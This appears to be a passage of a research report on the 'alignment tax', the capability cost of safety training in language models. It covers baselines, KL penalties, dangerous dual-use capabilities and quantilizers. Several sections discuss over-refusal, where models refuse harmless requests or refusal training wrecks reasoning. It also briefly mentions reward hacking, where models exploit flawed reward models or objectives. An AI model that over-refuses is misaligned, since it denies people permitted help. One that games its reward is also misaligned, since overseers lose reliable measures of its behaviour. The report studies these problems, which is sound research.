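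The last two rows show that capability losses can mislead as well. A damaged model knows less biology, so its biosecurity score improves even if nobody has done anything specific about weapons. To isolate the effect of a safety method, a researcher has to rule out changes in both directions. The constraint that Niu and colleagues use limits only losses. The measurement argument calls for a stricter one:

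|Perf_G(π_θ) − Perf_G(π_base)| ≤ ε

This excludes a method that makes a model both safer and much better at mathematics. The exclusion is consistent with the more cautious of Hendrycks and Mazeika's recommendations, though it seems odd. They consider the objection that safety researchers need more capable models to study long-term problems, and reply that plenty of other people are already advancing capabilities and safety researchers can use the results later. They also doubt that a well-intentioned lab could reliably keep a large lead by racing ahead, or that racing would reduce risk more than spending the same resources on safety.

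Research on calibration shows why holding capabilities fixed helps with measurement. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, while another is right 90% of the time and always states 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, a difference due entirely to accuracy.

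Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between chat models' accuracy and their performance on the Brier score. They accept that the score may isolate calibration when researchers compare calibration techniques on a single model. But they consider holding the model constant a weak norm because later researchers can easily ignore it. For example, early metrics for models' robustness to corrupted data controlled for capability, but follow-up work moved away from them. Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design, such as root-mean-square calibration error, which had only a 20.1% correlation with accuracy.

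Correlations between models are also weak evidence of what training does to any one of them. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), stronger alignment of Qwen2.5-7B raised its TruthfulQA score from 56.37 to 61.05 but lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 82.22 to 65.50. Ren and colleagues' correlations would suggest that the two scores rise and fall together. The paper describes the overall loss of reasoning ability as slight, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of nearly 17 points on GSM8K.

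So researchers have to measure capabilities before and after safety training, whatever the correlations are, but they don't necessarily have to hold capabilities fixed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends measuring safety, fit with people's preferences and task performance together. A researcher could also give a second copy of the model the same amount of training without the safety component and compare the two. The measurement argument supports running such controls in an experiment, but it is a poor reason to withhold a model that is both safer and more useful.

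### Ruling out a model that refuses everything

If the only goal of training were to reduce harmful answers, a model that refused every request would be a perfect solution, even though it would be useless. Hubinger makes a similar point about AI development as a whole, arguing that a proposal to "do nothing" creates no direct risk but is unacceptable because it doesn't improve on what would have happened anyway. Requiring a minimum level of capability rules out the model that always refuses, because its benchmark scores would be close to zero.

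But almost any floor would do this. A model whose score falls from 80 to zero fails whether the tolerance is 50 points or 1, so the argument can't justify a small ε. General benchmarks can also miss narrower over-refusal. A model that refuses every question about household chemicals could still do well at algebra and coding. Harmless requests that look harmful test for this more directly. A developer could also guard against bad trades between harm and usefulness by limiting harm and then maximising usefulness.

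Defenders of a tight limit can reply that safety training often does serious damage long before a model refuses everything. Some of the clearest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had built by training Qwen-32B-instruct on worked solutions. They fine-tuned it on one of two safety datasets of 1,000 examples each, going through the data five times.

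The first dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs every harmful question with the same brief thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The second, a subset of SafeChain, has long chains of reasoning that vary with the question. Huang and colleagues tested the resulting models on AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA (PhD-level multiple-choice science questions) and MATH500 (mathematics problems). The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 unseen harmful prompts that the model answered harmfully, as judged by an automatic moderation model.

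| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| with DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| with SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

Ten minutes of DirectRefusal training on eight H200 chips almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered average accuracy by 31 points and left the model worse on all three tests than Qwen-32B-instruct, which had never had the reasoning training. SafeChain lowered average accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers nearly twice as often as Qwen-32B-instruct.

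Niu and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to safety gradients that conflict with general skills, but the scores alone can't confirm this. Training on a thousand copies of one short thought may also have taught the model to stop thinking early. Some of the answers counted as "harmful" are also not clearly harmful. One of the paper's examples is a request for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word, which a language student might reasonably make. If many of the test prompts are like this, part of the safety gain comes from refusing reasonable requests.

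Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more reasoning models built from Qwen-32B-instruct. DirectRefusal lowered each model's GPQA score by about 15 points. With SafeChain, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only 1 point, and its harmful score fell from 50.70 to 42.10. Huang and colleagues suspect that the loss was small because SafeChain came from a related DeepSeek model, so its examples resembled the model's own writing. LIMO-32B lost 8 points with SafeChain, and its harmful score rose from 29.50 to 30.50. Because LIMO-32B became worse at both reasoning and safety, its results don't fit the trade-off between the two that Huang and colleagues describe.

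Huang and colleagues say the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their evidence is too narrow to support this, since all three models share one starting point and the experiment used only supervised fine-tuning. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning might give different results. The SafeChain paper had reported that its full dataset improved reasoning on some benchmarks. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes later work that got a better trade-off by using shorter reasoning in the safety data, and a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. Still, the experiment shows that a simple, cheap safety method can wipe out a model's most valuable skill, and that someone who checked only the harmful score would miss the loss.

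### The case for a negative alignment tax

All three arguments change if alignment can make a model more useful. The alignment tax would then be negative, and developers would adopt alignment methods out of self-interest. In a 2023 paper quoted on Wiktionary, Kornai and colleagues call this a "safety dividend".

Preference training is the best-known example. Ouyang and colleagues found that people much preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-3's. Leading developers have since adopted some form of preference training, which they would be unlikely to do if it made their products worse. Supporters of the idea argue that researchers should look for more methods like this, because companies will keep building more capable systems anyway.

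However, preference training usually teaches a model both to be helpful and to avoid harm. Suppose a base model scores 50 for usefulness, a version trained only to be helpful scores 82, and a version trained to be both helpful and harmless scores 80. The third version has a tax of −30 relative to the base model, but a tax of 2 relative to the helpful-only version. A rival could copy only the helpfulness training, so the 30-point gain gives nobody a commercial reason to include the harm-avoidance training. Competition would favour safety only if the same change made the model both safer and more useful, and the two effects were hard to separate.

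Research since 2025 gives mixed evidence on whether such changes exist. Reasoning is an obvious candidate, because a model that thinks before it answers could notice both a mistake in algebra and a dangerous request. The three safest models in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* are all reasoning models, and the paper credits reasoning and self-reflection for their safety. But their safety training also differs from that of the other models, so the ranking doesn't show the effect of reasoning alone. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) found that two Phi-4 reasoning models did well on reasoning benchmarks but significantly worse on safety than models trained with the paper's own method, which teaches reasoning specifically about safety. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, reasoning training more than tripled the harmful score. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Comprehensive Survey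 on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that the most advanced reasoning models are often at least as vulnerable as other models.

Even if reasoning did make models safer, this would show only that a capability can improve safety, whereas a negative tax requires safety training to improve capability. *Alignment Pretraining* tests something closer to this by adding synthetic data to a model's training mix to improve its alignment before post-training. The paper reports better alignment and a marginal effect on general capabilities, and suggests that minor changes might fix that effect. This is encouraging for adoption, but it is evidence of a small tax, so a rival could still gain something by skipping the method.

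## Whether the base model is the right baseline

An alignment tax is a difference between two scores, so its size depends partly on which model a researcher compares against. Most papers compare the aligned model with the one it was trained from. At least three other baselines are possible, and changing the baseline can turn a loss into a gain.

### Four baselines

A pretrained model has had no post-training. An instruction-tuned model is the version a developer releases for general use, and it has usually already had some safety training. A helpful-only model has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. A twin goes through the same training as the safety-trained model, except that the safety step is left out or replaced by an equal amount of ordinary training.

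In the earlier invented example, the pretrained model scored 50, the helpful-only version 82, and the version trained to be both helpful and harmless 80. A researcher gives the 80-point version another round of safety training, and its score drops to 79. An identical copy given an equally long round of ordinary training instead drops to 79.5, because any further training slightly lowers this model's score.

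| Baseline | Score | Tax | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 50 | −29 | The effect of all post-training together |
| Helpful-only | 82 | 3 | What a rival gains by skipping safety training entirely |
| Instruction-tuned | 80 | 1 | What existing users lose when the new version replaces the old |
| Twin | 79.5 | 0.5 | The effect of the new safety step alone |

With a tolerance of 1, the new model fails against the helpful-only baseline and passes against the other three. All four figures are correct, but they answer different questions, and a paper that reports one of them as "the alignment tax" answers only one of those questions.

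The distinction is less clear for the two projection methods described earlier, NSPO and OGPSA. Sun and colleagues define the tax as a loss relative to a pretrained model, but like Niu and colleagues, they start from instruction-tuned models that already had some safety training. Both teams therefore measure only the effect of further safety training, because any capabilities lost in the earlier training are already missing from the baseline score.

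Niu and colleagues' results show how much the comparison matters. Their rival methods include two versions of Llama3-8B-Instruct that they trained with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which people judged answers separately for safety and helpfulness. One version learned only from the safety labels and the other only from the helpfulness rankings. MATH is a set of competition problems, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and MMLU is a set of exam questions across many subjects.

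| Test | Start | Helpfulness only | Safety only | Tax from the start | Tax from helpfulness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.44 | 59.97 | 62.55 | 12.89 | −2.58 |
| MATH | 27.55 | 22.26 | 22.85 | 4.70 | −0.59 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.37 | 10.48 | 10.71 | 2.66 | −0.23 |
| MMLU | 63.79 | 60.47 | 57.78 | 6.01 | 2.69 |

After safety training, the model scored nearly 13 points lower on school mathematics than the base model. But a version trained without safety labels lost even more, which suggests that the damage came from the data or the training settings rather than from safety as such. When that version is used as the baseline instead, MMLU is the only benchmark where a sizeable part of the loss remains, a little under half.

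The helpfulness-only version isn't a clean control, though, because it started from a model that already had safety training and lost much of it. Its rate of harmful answers on AdvBench rose from 1.36% to 37.41%. Safety-only DPO had a rate of 0.06%, about 1 point lower than the starting model and 37 points lower than the helpfulness-only version. So changing the baseline changes the measured benefit of safety training as well as its cost.

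The same is true of reasoning models. In the *Safety Tax* experiment, SafeChain lowered the reasoning model's score by 7 points, but the result was still about 16 points above the score of Qwen-32B-instruct, the model before its reasoning training.

### Does the starting model have any authority?

A constraint on capability loss uses the starting model's scores as a baseline that training has to maintain. The argument against using this baseline has three premises.

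A base model's abilities depend on its developers' choices about data and training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from DeepSeek, compares pretrained models from two generations. The largest new model answered 55.2% of a set of short factual questions correctly, against 28.3% for its predecessor, but scored lower on BigCodeBench, a programming test (59.2 against 63.9). Between the two generations, DeepSeek had changed the architecture, filtered out templated web pages and added more long documents. If safety training had caused the 4.7-point drop, the new model would have failed any standard that allowed a loss of only a point or two. DeepSeek did not treat the older model's programming score as a minimum, and it called the new model a "decisive leap in capability", which is a reasonable description of the scores as a whole.

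Developers make these choices based on their budget, the text they have and the tests they track, rather than to give every ability its proper level. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* learned mostly from DCLM, a collection of web text whose makers had tuned it heavily on benchmarks including MMLU, GSM8K and PIQA (a test of everyday physical reasoning). The paper notes that adding any untuned data to such a mix might be expected to lower those scores. Part of a base model's high score may therefore reflect how well someone fitted its training data to the test.

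The remaining premise is that if nobody chose a capability level because it was right, the level alone is no reason to keep it. A defender of the baseline could fairly answer that companies spend heavily to raise particular scores because customers value those skills, so a high starting score is evidence of value. But then the reason to protect a skill is its value, which differs from skill to skill. A limit on how far the average score can fall protects a skill the developer paid for and one the model picked up by accident from web text equally.

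### What developers do when they want more capability

Developers often let training move a model further from its starting point when they want to make it more capable. The clearest cases come from reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the final answer.

*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, drops the KL penalty, arguing that a model learning to produce long chains of thought has to move far from where it began, so penalizing that movement is unnecessary. Its method raised Qwen2.5-32B from near zero to 50% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, while ordinary GRPO reached 30%. The paper attributes that difference to five other changes, so the result doesn't show what removing the penalty contributed.

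*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) isolates the penalty's effect better. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a penalty weight of 0.001, then continued training it both with and without the penalty. With the penalty, the model moved back towards the reference model and its AIME score largely stopped improving. They set the weight to zero for the models they released.

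ProRL, a method that Liu and colleagues published in 2025, keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model in training and clears the optimizer's memory of past updates. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated distance from the reference comes to dominate the objective. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) applied the same technique as ProRL to a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Validation scores were falling at the end of the first run and rose again after a reset with otherwise unchanged settings. One experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also replaced the reference, every 400 steps.

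Resets weaken the original model's influence by a calculable amount. In the formula for the best model under a KL penalty, each answer's probability is multiplied by exp(r/β). If a run reaches that optimum and the next run uses it as the reference, the factor applies again. After k rounds the factor is exp(kr/β), the same as for a single run with a penalty of β/k. In the earlier invented example, five rounds at β = 0.5 give the same result as one at β = 0.1, and the probability of the detailed harmful answer falls from 0.8% to 0.0003%.

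*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resetting the reference model during preference training worked better than starting with a weaker penalty. It suggests that each new reference keeps the model near a region where the previous round had already found good answers.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for resets. In its example, the starting model needs at most six attempts, on average, to produce a best possible answer. Training with a fixed reference then makes that answer exponentially rare even as the average reward rises, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. A strong penalty for moving away from the reference would keep the model too close to it to reach the best reward, while a weak one pulls the model back only after the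 best answer has become rare. Resets allow a strong penalty at every stage while still letting the model move far from where it started. The proof shows that a fixed reference can fail badly, but not how often it does.

Use of KL penalties varies in 2026. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (November 2026) describes five training runs without a KL penalty, on tasks such as software engineering and reading charts. *DeepSeek-V4* kept its reinforcement learning settings close to those of earlier DeepSeek models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the paper on one of those models, reported that the best penalty strength varies by subject and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none.

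Other developers have found good reasons to keep the penalty. *Scaling Up RL* kept a very small penalty weight of 0.0001, and argues that dropping the penalty suits models fresh from pretraining better than models that already reason well. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that the penalty stabilized preference training when a run collapsed early. With a larger and better reward model, training was already stable and omitting the penalty did no harm. This matters for safety training, which usually relies on a learned judge of harmfulness that a model can exploit, rather than a program that checks mathematical answers.

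All these developers use the reference model to keep training steady, and they change or drop it when it gets in the way. This counts against the idea that the starting model's behavior deserves preserving for its own sake. But they loosened the penalty to raise benchmark scores, so their choices don't show that they would accept lower ones.

### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for status quo bias, an unreasoned attachment to the way things are, in debates about human enhancement. Many people believe that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall, so Bostrom and Ord ask whether lowering it would be good. Someone who thinks both changes would be bad has to explain why the present level is the best one. Without an explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

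This report applies Bostrom and Ord's test to safety training, which they did not discuss. Among the four invented models, a developer who starts from A with a tolerance of 1 rejects the safer C in favour of B. Suppose the developer had instead started with C and could turn it into B for free. The model would gain 2.5 points but give 40 more harmful answers per thousand. A developer who also rejects this change prefers B to C when starting from A, but C to B when starting from C.

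The constraint produces this pattern. With a tolerance of 1 and the same four models available each time, it selects B for a developer who starts from A or B, C for one who starts from C, and D for one who starts from D. The test also works for single abilities. A developer who wouldn't accept a little more harm to teach a model an ability it had never learned needs a reason to accept the same harm to keep a model from losing that ability.

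The best reply is that taking something away differs from never providing it. Bostrom and Ord accept that a change can do harm during the transition even when the end result is better. Suppose a small translation agency has built its business around a model's ability to translate Icelandic. If an update ruins that ability, the agency loses work and has to find or build a replacement, perhaps with little warning. If the model had never been able to translate Icelandic, the agency would have made other plans.

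This justifies treating losses and missed gains differently, but only to the extent that people rely on the existing model. Nobody depends on an unreleased research model. Many people use Llama3-8B-Instruct, but they can keep the copy they downloaded, so a safer version takes nothing from them. Users lose the most when a company hosts a model and withdraws the old version. Even then, the company can give notice or run both versions for a while, and users adjust only once, whereas the extra harmful answers continue for as long as the less safe model is in use.

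Bostrom and Ord's second test, the double reversal test, helps to separate the disruption of switching from habit. In this case, the test is to imagine that a bug turns a released model B into C, and that users then adjust. Should the developer repair the bug, knowing that the repair brings back 40 harmful answers per thousand? If so, the 2.5 points are worth the extra harmful answers in themselves, and the developer was right to reject C. If not, the original objection to C came from the disruption of switching or from mere familiarity, and only the disruption deserves any weight.

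### When there is no starting model

Some safety methods act before there is a base model to preserve. *Alignment Pretraining* tests whether reading about well-behaved AI systems during pretraining makes a model behave better. The researchers trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of web text and then 50 billion more of higher-quality and longer text. One model got the ordinary mix. A second also got synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems act well in high-stakes situations. A third got extra stories of AI misbehaving, and a fourth got a mix with most discussion of AI filtered out.

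The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. When the synthetic documents covered a scenario's subject, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the model with good examples 9%. When they didn't, the rates were 40% and 6%. Filtering lowered the ordinary model's rates less, to 31% on covered subjects and 22% on the others, and extra stories of misbehavior raised the rate on covered subjects to 51%. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with good examples 9%. Because fairly weak models were choosing between two written options, these results are better evidence about propensity than about what a capable agent would do.

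The formula Perf_G(π_base) − ε has nothing to refer to here, because the intervention helps to create the base model. The ordinary model serves as a twin instead. After post-training, its average over seven capability tests was 0.49, against 0.45 for the model with good examples. The losses were uneven:

| Test | Ordinary mix | With good examples |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.85 | 0.74 |
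| PIQA (physical reasoning) | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| MMLU | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| IFEval | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The paper also tested adding the documents later, in versions that branched off from the ordinary model either after the first 500 billion tokens or at the very end. Both averaged 0.47. These versions do have an earlier checkpoint, but comparing it with the finished model would credit the safety documents with everything else the model learned in between, so the ordinary model is still the better comparison.

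Comparing twin models is also imperfect. The model with good examples read about 1% more text, in a different order, and the researchers had enough compute for only one run of each kind. Two runs of the same recipe would also differ somewhat by chance, so nobody knows how much of the 4-point gap the documents caused. Each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100 chip, so five runs of each recipe, which would give a rough idea, would take about 200,000. A company training its largest model could hardly justify even one full-sized twin.

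### A measuring point, not an ideal

A defender of the usual baseline can use the starting model as a reference point without believing that trained models ought to match it. The starting model already exists, its weights don't change, and if it is open, anyone can download it and repeat the measurement. Its score also cancels out when comparing two methods that start from the same model. If one method ends at 78 and the other at 76, the first is 2 points ahead whether they started from 80 or 75. Niu and colleagues' finding that projection preserved more capability than plain training therefore doesn't depend on their starting model being the right standard.

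The starting score cancels out when methods are compared by changes in points, but not when they are compared by percentage changes. Sun and colleagues average each method's percentage gains over the starting scores on ten tests. For Qwen with supervised fine-tuning, the average gain is 39.1% for OGPSA, 36.4% for LoRA (which trains only a small set of added parameters) and 33.9% for plain fine-tuning. Tests with low starting scores dominate these averages. On a safety test called WildChat, OGPSA's rise from 16.0 to 57.6 counts as 260%. Averaged in points, the gains are 10.3 for LoRA, 10.2 for OGPSA and 9.9 for plain fine-tuning, so most of OGPSA's lead comes from dividing by the starting score. Sun and colleagues advise readers not to rely on the aggregate alone.

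Several developers already measure how far a trained model moves from its starting model without forcing it to stay close. *Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes training with the KL penalty switched off but still tracks the divergence, which stayed below 0.3 over 150 steps. The training curves in *Olmo 3* (2025) show divergence from the reference model growing as the reward rises. *Euston* (2026) trains a model not to go along with false mathematical claims. Because it uses a low KL penalty of 0.001, it treats its separate test of general ability as essential.

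A fixed baseline also reveals small losses that add up over many updates. Suppose a company updates a model ten times, and each update lowers its capability score by 1 point. If the company compares each version only with the previous one and tolerates a 1-point loss, every update passes. Comparing the tenth version with the original shows the full 10-point loss, and the company can then ask whether the added safety was worth it.

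## When losing a capability is desirable

Comparing a model with a fixed baseline shows how much capability it has lost, but some losses may be good in themselves, because a capability's value depends on who uses it and for what. For some capabilities, the expected harm across all uses is greater than the expected benefit, so people are better off if a model lacks them. But if a general score includes tasks that need such a capability, losing it lowers the score, and a limit on the alignment tax counts the improvement against the alignment method.

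### What a capability is worth

Suppose a model can find flaws in the software that runs factories. Engineers account for nearly all of the million uses of this ability each year and gain $10 from each, but ten uses lead to attacks that each do $2 million of damage. The benefit is about $10 million and the harm is $20 million, so the ability does more harm than good. With two attacks instead of ten, the harm would be $4 million, and the same ability would be well worth having.

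The calculation should include only harm that attackers couldn't do without the model. If eight of the ten attackers could do the same damage with a rival's model, taking the ability away prevents only two attacks. This matters in cybersecurity because rivals catch up quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because of its skill at hacking. About six weeks later, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues predicted in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that models this capable would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. If they are right, one developer can prevent less and less harm by withholding the skill.

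The balance between attack and defence can also change, so losing the ability to find software flaws could be desirable in 2026 and harmful a few years later. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compares language models with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws faster, as people had feared, but defenders now rely on them to secure widely used software. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to favour defenders in the long run too, though attackers could gain more at first if developers release the models carelessly.

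### Defenders need the same skills

The claim that some capabilities do more harm than good is easiest to doubt when defenders need those same capabilities. In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) give the example of virology, which is essential for developing vaccines but can also help someone make a pathogen. Carlini and colleagues similarly report that the same improvements made Mythos Preview better at both patching and exploiting software flaws.

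However, attackers and defenders need only some of the same skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from developing an exploit, a way of using the flaw to make software do something its owner never allowed. An attacker needs both skills, but a defender can often repair a flaw without exploiting it. A model that could find flaws but not exploit them would therefore help defenders much more than attackers.

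Removing a model's skill at exploits would still have drawbacks for defenders. Epoch AI found that this skill helps a model check whether a suspected flaw is real, which saves people from investigating false alarms. Two companies also reported that Mythos Preview combined several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor flaws to fix.

Defenders' overall gain from Mythos Preview is harder to measure. Across 21 large organizations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to organizations securing their software, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

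Losing a narrow skill is easier to justify than losing a whole subject. Siddiqui and colleagues would forbid detailed practical guidance on making human pathogens more lethal, whatever reason a user gives. Very few people have a legitimate use for such guidance, and a single misuse could kill a great many. This reasoning doesn't support removing knowledge of virology in general, and it is useful only if training can remove the narrow skill and leave the rest. Researchers have tested this in experiments on selective removal.

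### Restricting access instead

Even if a skill does more harm than good when everyone has it, some people may be better off with it. Suppose the developer in the factory example checks users' identities and limits the skill to verified engineers. Some engineers never apply and a few attackers get through, so 70% of the benefit and 10% of the harm remain.

| Who can use the skill | Benefit | Harm | Net value |
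|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $10 million | $20 million | −$10 million |
| Verified users | $7 million | $2 million | +$5 million |
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Removing the skill is better than giving it to everyone but worse than restricting access to it. Anyone arguing for removal therefore has to show that it is better than restricted access as well as open access.

Anthropic restricted access to the cyber skills of Mythos Preview's successor. It released one underlying model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 for approved users and Claude Fable 5 for the public. Separate systems called safety classifiers screen Fable 5's requests and answers, and pass risky cyber requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. As a result, Fable 5 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, although the skill remains in its weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos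 5.1 describes the same arrangement for the next model.

Restriction works only while the developer controls every copy. Anyone who downloads or steals a model's weights can run it without the classifiers. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore argue that controlling what goes into the training data is the most robust defence for downloadable models. Publishing the weights eliminates the middle row of the table, leaving a choice between losing $10 million and losing nothing. So the argument for removal is much stronger for downloadable models than for models that a company runs on its own computers.

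### Counting the loss separately

A general score can mislead even when everyone agrees that a loss is desirable. Of the four invented models introduced earlier, model C scored 3 points below model A, exceeding the tolerance of 1 point, so applying the rule meant choosing model B, which was less safe. Suppose dangerous tasks make up 5% of the benchmark and account for 2.5 of the 3 points C lost.

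| Model | Dangerous tasks (5%) | Other tasks (95%) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| C | 30 | 79.5 | 77 |

On the other tasks, C's average fell by about 0.5 points, which is within a tolerance of 1. The rule now selects C, the safer model, instead of B. Model D would still fail, because even a score of zero on every dangerous task would account for only 4 of its 10 lost points, and its average on the other tasks would have fallen by more than 6.

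Ordinary benchmarks contain enough sensitive material that removing a model's knowledge of it can noticeably lower the model's score. Two of the 57 subjects in MMLU are virology and computer security. If every subject counts equally, a model that falls from 80% to random guessing (25%) on those two loses about 1.9 points overall, which would exceed a 1-point limit on acceptable loss. But most virology exam questions are about ordinary medicine, so only someone who thought a model should know no virology would want this loss.

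Counting dangerous tasks separately also makes it possible to cheat. A researcher who sees the scores first could label whatever abilities the model lost as dangerous. Naming the dangerous tasks before training prevents this.

Giving C extra credit for its 50-point fall on dangerous tasks could count the same improvement twice. A model that doesn't know how to do something harmful can't give a useful harmful answer, so its harmful-answer rate may already reflect the lost skill. Leaving the dangerous tasks out of the capability score avoids this problem.

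### Capability control as a separate goal

Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish capability control from alignment by its goal. They define capability control as setting and enforcing limits on what a model can be made to do, including by people trying to get around the limits. In their view, alignment is about following human intentions and values, which depend heavily on context. For example, an explanation that is suitable in a classroom may be illegal somewhere else. Capability control instead sets a few prohibitions that apply in every context.

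One practical argument for absolute prohibitions is that attackers exploit a model's sensitivity to context by presenting harmful requests as educational. A model that tries to judge each request on its merits will sometimes comply, whereas under an absolute prohibition the claimed purpose makes no difference.

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that developers need separate controls as a backstop for when alignment fails. This answers the objection that a perfectly aligned model would decline harmful requests anyway. They also argue that removing a dangerous skill helps even if knowledge in a large model is too interconnected for the removal to be clean, because recovering the skill would still take more resources, and most attackers have limited resources.

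Absolute prohibitions also block legitimate users, who sometimes need the forbidden capabilities. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that it is difficult to set hard limits on dual-use knowledge without damaging what harmless work requires. Their proposal therefore suits a short list of skills that hardly anyone can put to good use, but it is much less suited to most of cybersecurity.

Developers usually train for alignment and capability control together, which makes it hard to tell which of them causes the loss of capability known as the alignment tax. Their proposal leads Siddiqui and colleagues to suspect that capability control causes most of it. They point to over-refusal, which they attribute to safety guardrails and not to any weakness in following what users want.

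Over-refusal is weak evidence that safety training reduces a model's capabilities, since a model that declines a harmless chemistry question may still know the answer. The experiments described earlier gave mixed results. DirectRefusal, which taught only refusals, badly damaged a model's reasoning. But GPT-3, Niu and colleagues' helpfulness-only version of Llama, and Yuan's model all lost capability in training that was not mainly about safety.

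To test the conjecture, researchers could give four copies of one model equal amounts of further training. One copy would get ordinary text. Another would learn to follow users' intentions without learning any refusals. A third would learn only to refuse or forget a fixed list of dangerous topics, and the last would get both kinds of training. The researchers would then test all four on harmless tasks and count refusals separately from wrong answers. The results might look like this:

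| Further training | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 79.5 |
| Alignment only | 79 |
| Capability control only | 77.5 |
| Both | 76.5 |

In this invented case, the two kinds of training together lower the model's score by 3 points. Alignment training alone lowers it by 0.5 and capability control alone by 2, while the remaining 0.5 appears only when the two are combined. The conjecture would be right, since capability control alone accounts for two thirds of the drop. A fair comparison would need datasets matched in length and writing style, and several training runs for each copy.

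A positive result would not mean that most of the tax is desirable, because capability control can also damage skills that nobody wanted to control, as DirectRefusal did with mathematics.

### Abilities that are dangerous in the system's own hands

Some researchers want AI systems to lack certain abilities because of what the systems might do themselves, apart from any misuse by people. A system that searches very hard for the highest-scoring plan may find one that exploits a mistake in how people defined the score.

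Jessica Taylor proposed a deliberately weaker kind of search in *Quantilizers* (2016). It requires a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some ordinary source of behavior, such as a person doing the job. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q of the base distribution, and picks at random from those actions in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top tenth of what that person might do.

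This limits harm even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. If Q is the quantilizer's distribution and c(a) is the harm from action a, which cannot be negative, then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) c(a) = E_γ[c] / q

So with q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times what the ordinary source of behavior would cause.

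Suppose a company's staff are equally likely to propose any of 1,000 business plans. The company forecasts an expected profit of $1,000 for the lowest-ranked plan, $2,000 for the next, and so on up to $1 million. The top plan is a fraud, and its expected profit is that high only because the forecast leaves out the chance of prosecution.

| How the plan is chosen | Average forecast profit | Chance of choosing the fraud |
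|---|---|---|
| At random | $500,500 | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | $950,500 | 1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | $995,500 | 10% |
| Highest forecast profit | $1,000,000 | 100% |

The quantilizer with q = 0.1 lowers the forecast profit by about 5% and the chance of fraud from 100% to 1%. Unlike the quantilizer, the KL penalty used in preference training doesn't cap how much an answer's probability can rise, so a high enough reward can make even a very unlikely answer almost certain.

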